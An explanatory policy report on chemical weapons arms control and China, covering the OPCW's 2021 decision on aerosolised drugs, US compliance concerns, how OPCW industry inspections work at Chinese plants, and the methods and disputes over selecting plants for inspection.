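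### The 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs

In October 2002, armed Chechens took hundreds of people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. Russian special forces pumped a gas into the building before storming it, and Russia's health minister later said the gas contained derivatives of fentanyl. More than 100 hostages died, most of them from the gas.

The practical case against using anaesthetic drugs as police weapons is that nobody can control how much each person inhales. An anaesthetist chooses a dose for each patient and watches their breathing, which is impossible with a cloud of gas in a theatre. People near a vent inhale more than people further away, and an amount that sedates one person can stop another from breathing.

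The Convention bans chemicals by purpose, so it allows them for law enforcement, including riot control, as long as their types and quantities suit that purpose. Police can therefore lawfully use tear gas. A government developing fentanyl grenades might claim the same exception, and it could then stockpile a weapon its army might also use.

The OPCW's members voted to close this gap on 1 December 2021. They decided that spraying or dispersing drugs that act on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" under the Convention. The vote was 85 to 10, according to the U.S. State Department. The decision interprets the Convention and does not amend it. Its formal title, as given in *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank FDD, begins with the word "Understanding". The decision covers only aerosols, so hospitals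 can still use the drugs and laboratories can still study them.

China objected in a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria, arguing that the Convention lets members "choose their own method of law enforcement" if they respect its rules on the purpose, type and quantity of chemicals. The Convention does contain the exception they relied on, and it does not mention drugs that act on the nervous system. Supporters of the decision could reply that the words "types and quantities" must exclude something, and that a chemical nobody can dose safely is not a suitable type for police work. The underlying disagreement was over whether each government should judge what was suitable, as China and its partners wanted, or whether the members could judge it together, as the majority thought.

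The State Department treated China's objection to the decision as support for its concerns about Chinese research, but the objection is weak evidence. China's vote is as compatible with a general objection to being outvoted on points of law as it is with a weapons project. American officials had promoted the decision partly because of Iran and Russia, and the State Department did not name China when it explained this. Beijing also dislikes majority decisions that settle what the Convention means. In November 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still warning that members must not misinterpret the Convention or apply it selectively. On the other hand, a government with no interest in such weapons would have given up very little by accepting the decision.

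### Cancelled meetings and Chinese replies

The United States and China used to hold regular talks about chemical and biological weapons. In 2020 Chinese officials postponed an online meeting on the Convention for unspecified "technical reasons". The two sides proposed a new date in early 2022, but China cancelled that meeting. An American official told The Washington Times (2024) that China had been postponing these consultations since 2020.

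Some contact continued. The U.S. State Department describes two exchanges in November 2023, one on the sidelines of the OPCW's annual conference and the other during arms control talks in Washington. At the conference, the Americans raised the possible development of aerosolised fentanyl, and the Chinese delegates replied that China does not use fentanyl for law enforcement.

The Americans had asked about development and were worried about the armed forces, but China's reply concerned use in law enforcement. It therefore left their question unanswered. Like the 1989 statement, it was in the present tense and did not cover the past. Diplomats often answer this way, and it does not prove that China has something to hide.

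In November 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in prepared remarks to the whole OPCW conference that the United States had "compliance concerns" about Chinese research on these drugs and toxins.

Beijing has also answered criticism by pointing to the United States, which the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said was the last member to finish destroying its stockpile. She is quoted in *China Distorts US Actions in Eliminating its Chemical Weapons*, an article from the US government's broadcaster, VOA. Mao was right, but this has no bearing on what Chinese military laboratories are doing.

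### What evidence there is, and what inspectors could find

The American case against China looks weaker than the American cases against some other countries. For Burma, the U.S. State Department published photographs of the laboratory, the reactors and the filling of an aerial bomb with mustard agent, and named the officer in charge. For Iran, it cited leaked documents from a military university that described how to make and test prototype grenades that spread medetomidine, an anaesthetic.

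The 2022 findings on China name no institute, scientist or study. They refer to interest in military uses and to research that could have either a peaceful or a hostile purpose. In 2021 the US Commerce Department imposed sanctions on China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and related institutes, but The Washington Times notes that the reason was alleged "brain-control weaponry". The classified reports may contain better evidence. The public ones support the conclusion that the Chinese military studies substances of concern, but not that it is making weapons out of them.

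China's ambassador says that none of the more than 540 industry inspections in China has left an issue unresolved. Even if this is accurate, it does not settle the American doubts, because the inspectors went to civilian plants that China had declared, and the Americans are concerned about military research.

Much of that research would not appear in a declaration of civilian plants. Fentanyl is on none of the Convention's three schedules. A factory that makes unlisted organic chemicals is open to inspection only if it makes them in bulk, and a laboratory studying a drug this potent needs very little of it. Ricin and saxitoxin, a toxin from marine algae, are more tightly controlled because they are on Schedule 1. But a laboratory may still make up to 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it, provided that the work is not for protection against chemical weapons.

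Inspectors who got into the right laboratory might find fentanyl and still have to work out why the scientists wanted it. Tests of a new painkiller on animals would look innocent. The inspectors would be more suspicious of tests of how far a cloud of the drug drifts from a grenade, although researchers working on gas masks might also need to study clouds. They would learn most from plans, budgets and munitions, which a government with a secret programme would be most likely to keep somewhere else.

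The same difficulty applies to the old charge of a hidden stockpile. Libya, which joined the Convention in 2004, declared a stockpile and received inspectors. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new authorities reported finding another 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs filled with mustard agent. Inspectors had not found them at the sites Libya had declared. Nothing comparable has been found in China, and the Libyan case is not evidence against it, but it shows that inspecting one place proves little about another.

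The Convention gives the United States formal ways to pursue its doubts about China. One is a request for clarification, which 45 countries sent to Russia in October 2021 after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Another is a challenge inspection, which no member has ever requested. The reports of 2022 and 2024, in their sections on China, mention only bilateral talks, monitoring and work with partners, none of which obliges China to open a military laboratory. American officials may think their evidence is too weak for a formal step or too secret to reveal. They may also doubt that inspectors would find anything.

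## How an industry inspection works at a Chinese plant

Inspectors at China's civilian plants check a company's declaration and look for signs that it is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. This is a much narrower purpose than settling American doubts about China's military laboratories.

The Convention sets the same steps and time limits for every member. Chinese law spells out what a company must report and what it must do for inspectors, but describes the visit itself only briefly. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UK National Authority, the office that hosts inspectors in Britain, gives a fuller account. A Chinese host may do some things differently, but must work within the same limits.

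### The company's report

Jiangsu, a coastal province, received nine of China's 28 industry inspections in 2016. A factory there that makes a Schedule 2 chemical for pesticides would deal with Chinese officials long before an inspector arrived. The government's 1995 regulations, revised in 2011, sort controlled chemicals into four categories. The first three roughly match the Convention's schedules, and the fourth covers unlisted organic chemicals.

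Detailed rules followed in March 1997, seven weeks before the Convention took effect. The first version, *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (1997), from China's Ministry of Chemical Industry, covered foreign-owned companies and joint ventures, so a multinational cannot keep its Chinese plant out of the system. The current version, *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has been in force since January 2019. It requires the factory to get approval before it builds or enlarges a production line, and then a production licence that lasts five years. Provincial officials send experts to look at the plant, and the company must show that it can meet the Convention's requirements. A factory making unlisted chemicals needs this licence only if those chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which also occur in nerve agents or mustard gas.

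The company files its production figures through an online system. Local officials review them, the province combines and checks them, and the ministry prepares the national declaration. If the company expects to exceed its forecast for the year, it must report this at least 20 working days beforehand. It must keep its Schedule 2 records for three years, while Schedule 3 and OCPF plants must keep theirs for one. Inspectors normally review about the same periods. In February 2025 the ministry added trial standards for deadlines, reviews and corrections, according to ChemRadar's *Notice of the General Office of the Ministry of Industry* (2025).

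Inspections depend on local offices knowing which factories exist. The Xinjiang Department of Industry and Information Technology told local offices to find out which companies made or used controlled chemicals when it passed on the 2018 rules in *关于转发《〈中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例〉实施细则》的通知*. It said the region had many small and medium-sized firms, widely scattered and of uneven technical quality. The instruction suggests that officials there did not fully trust their own list.

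Companies also struggle to work out which of their products they must declare. In a position paper for an OPCW review conference, China (2023) called this a common difficulty for makers of unlisted organic chemicals. Chinese officials compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 of these chemicals in 2018, cross-checked it with the Secretariat and issued it in 2019. A company can look up a product and find its formula, its main use and the code to enter in the declaration. The catalogue is also free to download abroad, which is useful because wrong product codes are among the errors inspectors find most often in member states.

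### The declaration to The Hague

Members must report each year's activity by 31 March of the following year. They must also send forecasts for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants at least 60 days before the year begins. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), China sent most of its report for 2024 on 21 March 2025, and its forecasts for 2026 on 31 October, a day before the deadline. Twenty-one members with something to declare filed their 2024 reports late.

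China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022. Of these, 1,390 were above the thresholds for inspection, about 28 per cent of the world total, according to *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The number of inspectable sites had fallen by a fifth since 2008, although the Chinese chemical industry had grown. Mergers and closures of small plants may partly explain this, since the Convention counts sites, not total tonnage.

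The type of plant determines how much warning it gets and how long the inspectors can stay:

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Minimum notice before arrival at the plant | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum length of inspection | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
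| Records that inspectors check | Three previous years and the current one | Previous year and the current one | Previous year and the current one |

The two sides can agree to extend a visit, and the inspectors have up to another 24 hours to write their preliminary report. Schedule 1 facilities get the least warning, as little as 24 hours before the team reaches the country. Inspections of those facilities have no time limit.

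### Notice and arrival

The OPCW notifies China's national authority, the implementation office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The government must confirm receipt within an hour, according to a flow chart from Japan's industry ministry (METI) in *化学兵器禁止条約に基づく査察の概要*. The Jiangsu factory then has about two days to get ready. If it made only unlisted chemicals, it would have five days.

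A team usually has two to four inspectors, all from countries that belong to the Convention. Officials meet them at a designated airport, open the document that sets out their task, and check their UN passports and sealed equipment. The team must reach the plant within 12 hours of arriving in the country. Chinese rules require local authorities to help with transport, security and health arrangements.

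China has sometimes gone beyond the minimum to make these trips easier. During the pandemic it opened five temporary points of entry, let teams in during public holidays and allowed them to visit Schedule 2 plants in different provinces on one trip. Combined trips save the OPCW money and had helped reduce its backlog. But China was still limiting visits in 2022, when it received only 14 Schedule 2 inspections and one Schedule 1 inspection.

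Much of the preparation happens before any notice arrives. The National Office for the Implementation of Chemical Weapons Convention held a practice inspection at a petrochemical plant in Urumqi in August 2016, according to its report *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*. In Chongqing, a municipality in south-west China, officials planned to check two randomly chosen companies in 2025, 18 per cent of the local total. The plan, *关于印发2025年度监控化学品“双随机、一公开”执法检查工作方案的通知* (2025), from the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology, included readiness for an OPCW visit among the points to check.

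A group of 17 government departments coordinates the work nationally. Its seventh full meeting, in May 2025, covered international inspections among other subjects, according to *Inter-Ministerial Joint Meeting on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (GMT8 Press, 2025).

Other governments also prepare their companies for inspections, so rehearsals don't necessarily mean that officials are coaching companies to hide things. British officials visit newly declared Schedule 2 plants in advance, and Japanese officials try to visit a plant between the notice and the inspection. The US Commerce Department bureau that hosts inspection teams, BIS, offers similar help in *Lessons learned from industry inspections*.

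### Inside the plant

The visit begins with a company briefing, which usually takes about an hour but may last up to three. The inspectors need it because a declaration contains little about how the factory works. They may then tour the site before agreeing on an inspection plan with the company and the government escorts.

The inspectors want to see where the factory makes and stores its declared chemical. They also commonly ask to see laboratories, disused plants, waste treatment and first-aid rooms. A first-aid room can be informative because a company secretly handling nerve agents would probably keep antidotes that a pesticide factory does not need. Unusual air filters or gas detectors could also prompt questions. The inspectors can watch staff operate equipment but do not operate it themselves.

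At a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant, the inspectors check the company's records against the stock on site. They may ask for production logs, invoices, delivery notes and import or export records. From these they add up what the plant received and made, subtract what it used and shipped, and compare the result with what is there. Suppose a factory began the year with 20 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, made 150, turned 100 into pesticide and sold 45. It should have 25 tonnes left. If its tanks hold only 15, someone has to account for the other ten.

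At an OCPF, inspectors only have to verify the total amount of unlisted organic chemicals that the site produced in the previous year. They do not normally trace each product to its buyer, so an OCPF visit is a much weaker check on where chemicals go. The visit is useful mainly because a chemist can walk through the plant and judge whether the equipment fits the declared work.

Inspectors seldom take samples. They did so at one of the 27 industry inspections in China in 2015, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, and at one of the 28 in 2016, both at Schedule 2 plants. Plant staff draw the sample while the inspectors and escorts watch, and the inspectors analyse it on site if they can. They are testing for scheduled chemicals, so they don't need the formula for anything else in the tank. China has asked the OPCW to concentrate sampling and analysis on the riskier Schedule 2 plants because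 moving the equipment is expensive.

### What the company can keep secret

Companies can protect secrets through managed access. They may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, log off computers, remove unrelated papers from an office or let only one inspector into a sensitive room. They can also let the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. The UK National Authority advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. A company that hides something must still give the inspectors enough to show that it is complying.

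The inspectors may ask only for information they need for their task. Before they leave, the escorts check that the team has erased its computers and is taking no documents without the company's consent. The company can also ask for changes to business information in the draft report and has a say in how secret the final version should be. The 2018 rules require Chinese officials who handle the data to keep companies' commercial and technical secrets.

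This should be enough for most factories. Inspectors may see a year's invoices and look closely at a reactor, which would tell a competitor a good deal, but they have little use for a company's customer list and cannot take it with them. The remaining risk is that an inspector remembers a valuable detail and passes it on. Wiping hard drives cannot prevent that, so Chinese companies have to trust the OPCW's staff not to do it, as other companies do.

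### Reports and known errors

The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the company before the team leader and the national authority sign them. The leader then answers questions from superiors in The Hague, and the OPCW usually issues a final report within two weeks.

Inspectors record problems at three levels of seriousness. A wrong address or product code usually means only that the company must correct its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as a Schedule 2 activity the company left out of its declaration. An "uncertainty" is the most serious and very rare, and means that missing records or blocked access prevented the inspectors from accounting for the chemicals or ruling out Schedule 1 production.

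In November 2025 the Chinese delegation to the OPCW said that more than 500 industry inspections had not produced any issue requiring further attention. Four months later Shen made a weaker claim, that no issues were outstanding, which would also be true if China had had several issues and resolved them all. Neither statement rules out minor errors, which are common everywhere. The stronger claim could be true, since the OPCW records few such issues worldwide, but outsiders cannot check it because the inspection reports are confidential. In 2023 China asked the OPCW to reduce "ambiguity and arbitrary discretion" in how it evaluates results, so Chinese officials had presumably disagreed with some of its judgements, even if none of them was that an issue required further attention.

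The best-known alleged error concerns nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical. In 2010 the US State Department cited information about a spill of it at a Chinese pharmaceutical factory. NTI notes that the factory should have declared the chemical even if it existed only briefly as a step towards another product. The factory may have had an innocent reason for making it, such as the cancer drug, but failing to declare a Schedule 1 chemical would be far more serious than giving a wrong product code.

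It is unclear how the case ended. A year later, the State Department judged that China had accurately declared its historical weapons programme, but that is a separate question from whether a drug factory had filed its declaration. The case still shows how inspectors could miss an omission, because they would have no reason to visit a factory that had declared nothing.

### Penalties for refusing an inspection

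China's detailed rules first set out a company's duties towards foreign inspectors in the 2018 revision. In *关于《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则（修订征求意见稿）的说明* (posted in 2021), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology explained why it wanted to add them. It wrote that the OPCW was shifting its attention from destroying weapons to monitoring industry, and that this affected China most because it had the most plants open to inspection.

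A company that refuses or obstructs an inspection now faces an order to comply, a warning and a possible fine of up to 30,000 yuan, or roughly $4,000. That fine would hardly trouble a large chemical company. In Britain, by contrast, a company can be prosecuted. Companies that need a production licence probably worry more about losing it, since the ministry can refuse to renew it if they cannot meet the Convention's requirements. Refusing an inspection would also embarrass the government, because China, not the company, is answerable to the OPCW.

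### The number of inspections

These are China's own totals:

| Date | All inspections | Industry | Abandoned weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 429 | – | 100 |
| End of 2016 | 467 | – | 107 |
| April 2023 | 621 | 475 | 146 |
| End of 2024 | 701 | 508 | – |
| March 2025 | 710 | – | – |
| March 2026 | – | More than 540 | – |

Inspectors visited China 39 times in 2016: eight times to inspect Schedule 2 plants, seven for Schedule 3 plants, 13 for OCPFs and 11 for abandoned weapons. In 2015 they made 36 visits, with seven to Schedule 2 plants, 11 to Schedule 3 plants, nine to OCPFs and nine for abandoned weapons. Industry inspections slowed during the pandemic. China received 75 from 2018 to 2022, an average of 15 a year, and has received 33 a year since.

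The totals do not add up exactly. Adding the 39 inspections of 2016 to the previous total gives 468, one more than China reported, and the figures for abandoned weapons are off by four. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 466 industry inspections by the end of 2022. Adding 33 for each of the next two years gives 532, which is 24 more than the official figure of 508 for the end of 2024.

The lower figure most likely covers only civilian plants, while the higher count may also include China's small Schedule 1 facility, which belongs to the military's Institute of Chemical Defence. OPCW staff made a technical visit there in June 2019, so China has allowed them some access to its armed forces, at least at a site it has declared.

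### How intrusive the inspections are

Other chemical-producing countries accept the same routine. Japan had received more than 300 inspections by April 2019, according to METI's *ＯＰＣＷ国際検査対応マニュアル* (2019). China has a much larger industry but had received only about 390 industry inspections by the end of 2017. Britain receives about ten a year. In the United States, about 725 businesses report under the Convention, according to PolicyRisk's summary of an official notice, *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance* (2025). That is half the number of plant sites that China declares, though one business may own several.

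An inspection is quite intrusive for the company. Foreign chemists enter private property, question staff and read business records that the company would never show a competitor. The company cannot use trade secrets as a reason to turn them away. The visit is much less threatening to the Chinese government, which knows where the inspectors are going, has its officials accompany them, and has already collected the figures they will check.

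The two days' notice weakens the inspection somewhat, because a plant could use the time to move a few drums or remove a file. But it would take longer to rebuild a production line or invent three years of invoices that match the stock, the waste records and the customers' orders. A company acting alone would find it hard to deceive a careful team. Government help would make deception much easier, although a government planning to make weapons would have little reason to use a declared factory.

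Most Chinese plants also go many years without a visit. China has about 1,390 inspectable sites and receives 33 inspections a year, so a plant would be inspected once every 42 years on average. In the rest of the world, the average is about once every 22 years, based on the OPCW's totals for 2024. Inspectors return to Schedule 2 plants much more often, every three or four years in Britain, so an ordinary Chinese OCPF can expect to wait longer than the 42-year average. More inspections would shorten the wait. In March 2026, the UK government supported restoring the worldwide number to 241 a year, up from 200 in 2024 (*Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, 2026).

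## How plants are chosen for inspection, and China's objections

In 2024 the OPCW carried out 147 inspections of Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs, and 80 countries had civilian plants it could inspect. If the inspections had been divided equally among those countries, China would have received about two. If every plant had had the same chance of being chosen, China would have received about 40, because it has roughly 28 per cent of the world's inspectable sites. The Convention allows at most 20 a year in any one country. The number China receives therefore depends heavily on how the Secretariat picks plants, and governments have argued about that for more than twenty years.

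How sites are chosen matters less for the more dangerous chemicals, because inspectors visit a larger share of those sites. In 2024 they visited 39 per cent of Schedule 1 facilities and 18 per cent of Schedule 2 sites, but only 3 per cent each of Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs. The Secretariat selects Schedule 2 sites by assessing their risk. It selects Schedule 3 plants at random, using a method that the Executive Council approved in December 1999, according to the OPCW's *Updated Assessment of a Methodology for the Selection* (2013).

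OCPFs also go into a random draw, but members have never agreed on a permanent method for them. The Convention requires the Secretariat to weigh an equitable geographical distribution of inspections, the information it has about the plants, and proposals from member governments. "Equitable" could mean the same number of inspections for every country or the same chance for every plant. A country with more than a thousand plants would get far more inspections under the second rule.

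### A country first, then a plant

Inspections of OCPFs began in 2000. *Data Analytics and the CWC*, by two OPCW officials (Gulay and Forman, 2015), explains that the Secretariat at first drew a country, with each equally likely to be chosen, and then drew a plant within it.

This treated countries equally, but a plant's chance of inspection depended on how many plants its country had. Once the computer had picked a country with four plants, each plant had on average a one-in-four chance of inspection. In a country with 400 plants, the chance was one in 400, so a plant in the first country was a hundred times as likely to be inspected.

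The United States wanted more attention on the large chemical industries. In July 2003 DeSutter suggested that more OCPF inspections would ease some American concern about China, and US officials were planning to raise the idea with Beijing the following week. But extra inspections alone would have achieved little under the equal draw. If 80 countries were in the draw, another 80 inspections a year would have added about one in China.

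### The proposal to let members nominate plants

Switzerland and the United States proposed a different method, which an American expert, James Bradley, explained to about 45 delegates at a workshop in February 2004. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, the plan would have moved inspections from countries with few plants towards countries with many, though not in full proportion to the number of plants. The Secretariat would also have had 100 points to distribute among plants it thought deserved attention, with no more than five for any one plant and 15 for any one country.

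The controversial part gave every member 100 points to assign however it liked, and the Secretariat would average the results. Few foreign ministries had the staff to read roughly 4,000 declarations, so the Americans suggested simple rules. A government might put its points on phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine plants in neighbouring countries, for example, or on the ten countries with the most declarable plants, which would have included China.

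Delegates asked what would happen if several governments used their nominations to target one country. If 25 members submitted nominations and ten of them gave all their points to China, China would receive 40 of the 100 averaged points. If 100 members took part, the same ten could give it only ten points. The proposal would have limited this risk by reducing the weight of nominations until at least 25 countries had submitted them, but a determined group would still have had considerable influence. The 15-point limit on any one country applied only to the Secretariat.

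Italy objected that the plan would let the Secretariat and members allocate points against individual countries, which would politicise the selection. Brazil was concerned about confidentiality, and India questioned why the method should still pick a country before a plant. The American delegation thought the workshop had helped delegates understand the mathematics but had left serious political disagreements unresolved.

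Those disagreements continued at the 2008 review conference, where the United States failed to get language on members' nominations of plants to inspect into the final report, according to the US Embassy The Hague's *CWC Review Conference Part III* (2008). The Secretariat's selection methods since then have not included nominations. So no government can use the routine draw to direct inspectors to a particular Chinese factory, which removes one of the ways China feared others might abuse inspections.

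### A single draw from 2008

By 2007 the talks had gone on for three years without result. The US embassy wrote in another cable, *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2007), that "diplomats are hopeless at mathematics". The United States therefore asked the Director-General to have the Secretariat change part of the method on its own authority. The Secretariat did so in May 2007, in document S/641. The embassy reported that almost all delegations supported the change, but complained that the Secretariat had forgotten its promise to consult Washington before publishing.

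From January 2008, the new method replaced the two steps with a single weighted draw of plants. A plant's chance of being selected depended on how many plants its country had and on how relevant the Secretariat judged the plants to be, meaning roughly how easily they could contribute to a weapons programme.

The effect was visible within a year. According to the US State Department's *CWC* (2009), a set of instructions to American delegates, the 118 OCPF inspections of 2008 shifted towards countries with more plants. Asia and the group of Western countries received a larger share, and inspectors visited more plants of high or medium relevance. Seven of the inspections were in the United States, so Washington had also exposed itself to more inspections.

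### Pools ranked by relevance from 2012

The Secretariat revised the method again in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (S/962, 2011). The Secretariat wanted to direct more inspections to relevant plants without asking companies for more information.

For each country, the Secretariat ranks the OCPFs that inspectors have never visited and divides them into thirds. The most relevant third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the rest into pool C. It then combines the pools of all countries. Plants that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

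A fixed share of inspections goes to pool D. Of the remainder, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. In 2015, for example, the OPCW planned 169 OCPF inspections and set aside 34 for return visits. Of the 135 left for new plants, about 115 came from pool A. The small shares for pools B and C give even an unpromising plant some chance of a visit, which may deter a company from misusing it.

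Within each pool, the Secretariat gives every country geographical points, using a formula it had already applied since 2008:

geographical points = 1 + √n/2

Here *n* is the number of the country's eligible plants in the pool. A country with 400 plants gets 1 + 20/2, or 11 points, and a country with four gets 1 + 2/2, or 2 points. The first country has 100 times as many plants as the second but only 5.5 times as many points.

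The large country therefore gets more inspections, but each of its plants is much less likely to receive one. Eleven points shared among 400 plants come to 0.0275 each, while two points shared among four plants come to 0.5 each. On this part of the calculation, a plant in the small country is about 18 times as likely to be selected. That gap is much smaller than the hundredfold gap under the original method, but it still considerably favors countries like China.

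The other half of the calculation uses relevance. The Secretariat scores each site with a formula called A15:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | How the Secretariat sets it |
|---|---|
| N | The number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals |
| M (yearly output) | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for less or more than that |
| G (type of product) | 1, 3 or 7, depending on the product group |
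| P | 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine; otherwise 1 |
| A | 1 if inspectors have not visited in ten years; otherwise the years since the last visit divided by ten |

A site that inspectors have never visited, with four plants that make 5,000 tonnes of pesticides a year, some containing phosphorus, scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or 1,176. A single plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of a simple alcohol scores 1. The formula gives medium output a higher score than very high output, presumably because a huge plant usually makes one product continuously and would be harder to switch to another.

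To calculate a country's technical points, the Secretariat adds up the scores of the country's plants in the pool, takes half the square root of the total, and adds one. The country's chance in each draw is the average of its share of all geographical points and its share of all technical points. Each plant gets an equal part of its country's geographical share and a part of the technical share proportional to the plant's score.

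The selection process relies on what companies declare. China pointed out in 2023 that the items members most often get wrong include the product code, the number of plants on a site and the number of plants making phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine chemicals, which are three of the five factors in the score. An honest mistake could move a site into the wrong pool, and a company with something to hide would know which entries to manipulate.

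The pools did steer inspectors towards relevant plants. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2015), sites that scored at least 100 made up 17 per cent of those eligible for inspection in 2014 but received 47 per cent of the inspections.

But the score makes little difference inside a pool. In the plan for 2022, plants scoring below 10 made up 14 per cent of pool A but 25 per cent of the plants selected from it, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). The geographical points probably explain this. If a country has only one plant left in pool A, that plant gets all 1.5 of the country's points. A plant that shares its country's points with 349 others gets about a fiftieth as many, and a high relevance score only partly offsets this.

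### The yearly ceiling

The Convention also limits the combined number of inspections of Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs that a country can receive in a calendar year. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in the two categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can receive at most eight inspections, and one with 340 or more can receive at most 20. No single plant can receive more than two a year.

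China passed 340 sites long ago. Without the fixed maximum of 20, its 1,450 declared sites would allow about 70 inspections a year, if nearly all of them are Schedule 3 plants or OCPFs. China reached the maximum in both 2015 and 2016. The 2016 total was made up of seven inspections of Schedule 3 plants and 13 of OCPFs.

When the draw gives a country more inspections than the ceiling allows, the Secretariat passes the surplus to other countries. It does not publish their names, but China must be among the countries that reach the limit. The regional figures show the effect:

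| Region | Share of OCPFs, 2014 | Share of inspections, 2014 | Share of OCPFs, 2022 plan | Share of inspections, 2022 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58% | 41% | 59% | 51% |
| Western Europe and others | 31% | 39% | 31% | 32% |
| All other regions | 11% | 20% | 10% | 17% |

The ceiling causes only part of Asia's shortfall, since the square roots in the formula also favour regions with many small chemical industries. But the ceiling gives China its firm guarantee. If about 1,300 of its inspectable sites are Schedule 3 plants or OCPFs, the average wait for an inspection would be 65 years at 20 inspections a year, compared with about 28 years in the rest of the world.

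For the same reason, a larger inspection budget would not bring more of these visits to China. If members restored the worldwide total to 241, as Britain would like, China would still receive no more than 20 inspections of Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs. DeSutter hoped that more inspections would reassure Washington about China's industry, but that limit restricted how many more there could be.

The ceiling also helps explain where the recent increase in China's industry inspections came from. At least 13 of the 33 inspections China now receives each year must be at Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 sites, compared with eight in 2016. The OPCW made 42 Schedule 2 inspections worldwide in 2024, so China probably received at least a quarter of them. China separately objects to the growth in this category.

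### The changes since 2019

Members agreed in 2011 that the OPCW should give priority to plants it had never inspected. They also wanted at least half of the countries with inspectable plants, and if possible 60 per cent, to be inspected each year. These aims have begun to conflict, because most countries are running out of uninspected plants.

The number of countries receiving OCPF inspections rose to 47 in 2014 and then fell to 37 in 2019. That year, the Secretariat adjusted the method to make recently inspected plants less likely to be selected again. The number of countries in the plan for 2020 rose to 46, but the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020) warned that this improvement was unlikely to last. The plan for 2022 included OCPF inspections in 41 countries and only other industry inspections in one more. These 42 countries made up 53 per cent of those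 with inspectable plants.

Three-quarters of the countries with inspectable plants now have no uninspected OCPFs left, or almost none, and another 15 will soon reach that point. The OPCW expects that only four or five countries will still have large numbers. One of them had about 940 in the selection for 2019, assuming the same country had the most plants in each of the three pools. That country is almost certainly China, so inspectors have never visited most of China's inspectable plants.

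In 2020 the Secretariat concluded that the method only partly achieved its goals and recommended improvements. In 2023 it concluded that the method did achieve its goals, although it again reported that relevance had little effect on selection within the pools and that there was a shortage of new plants. It did not explain in the later report why its conclusion was more favourable.

### China's objections

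Beijing has set out its views in papers for the conferences that review the Convention every five years or so. China's *Position Paper* (2003) argued that the OPCW should inspect sites in proportion to their risk, with the most attention on chemical weapons and the least on plants making unlisted chemicals. China also wanted an equitable geographical distribution of inspections, and suggested that a plant might pose a higher risk in a country that had only a few.

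This last argument was convenient for China but not absurd. A government with three chemical plants may have few officials who understand them, and a country would not need a large industry to make weapons. But the argument better supports guaranteeing small countries some inspections than giving large countries few. Having hundreds of factories does not make any one of them safer, and officials may find it harder to keep track of what each is doing.

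The People's Republic of China's *Position Paper* (2008) was more direct. Submitted in March, three months after the Director-General's new selection method took effect, it called OCPFs the lowest-risk category, noted their "extremely uneven geographical distribution", and insisted that members should change the method only by consensus. At the conference that followed, early drafts from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, went further and claimed that unlisted organic chemicals posed no risk at all. The United States and its allies got that claim removed.

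China had already asked in 2003 that the Secretariat obtain the Council's approval before changing the method, but it didn't get this either. For the 2012 revision, two ambassadors led consultations and recommended the main changes, but the Council only "noted" their report, and the Director-General then introduced the method as an interim measure. In 2023 China again complained about temporary measures, saying they needed a mandate from the members. China has a fair point about who should decide, since an interim arrangement that lasts more than a decade is hard to tell from a permanent one. However, a consensus rule would also have let any member keep the original equal draw, which suited China well.

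The 2023 paper has the most detailed proposals. China cited a Secretariat forecast that OCPF inspections would reach a "tipping point" within five to eight years, when the number of countries with uninspected plants would fall from 50 to 30. China argued that this would worsen the geographical imbalance, and that geographical distribution should be the primary factor in the draw. The Convention lists that factor first, but the Secretariat gives it the same weight as relevance.

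China proposes treating a plant as uninspected once enough years have passed since its first inspection. Plants in Europe and elsewhere would then return to the pools, and Chinese plants would make up a smaller share of them. The paper cites a 2011 guideline that no country should go more than about eight years between industry inspections, but this gives the proposal little support because it applies to countries rather than individual plants. A better argument is that a factory can change completely in fifteen years, so an old inspection report may describe equipment that no longer exists.

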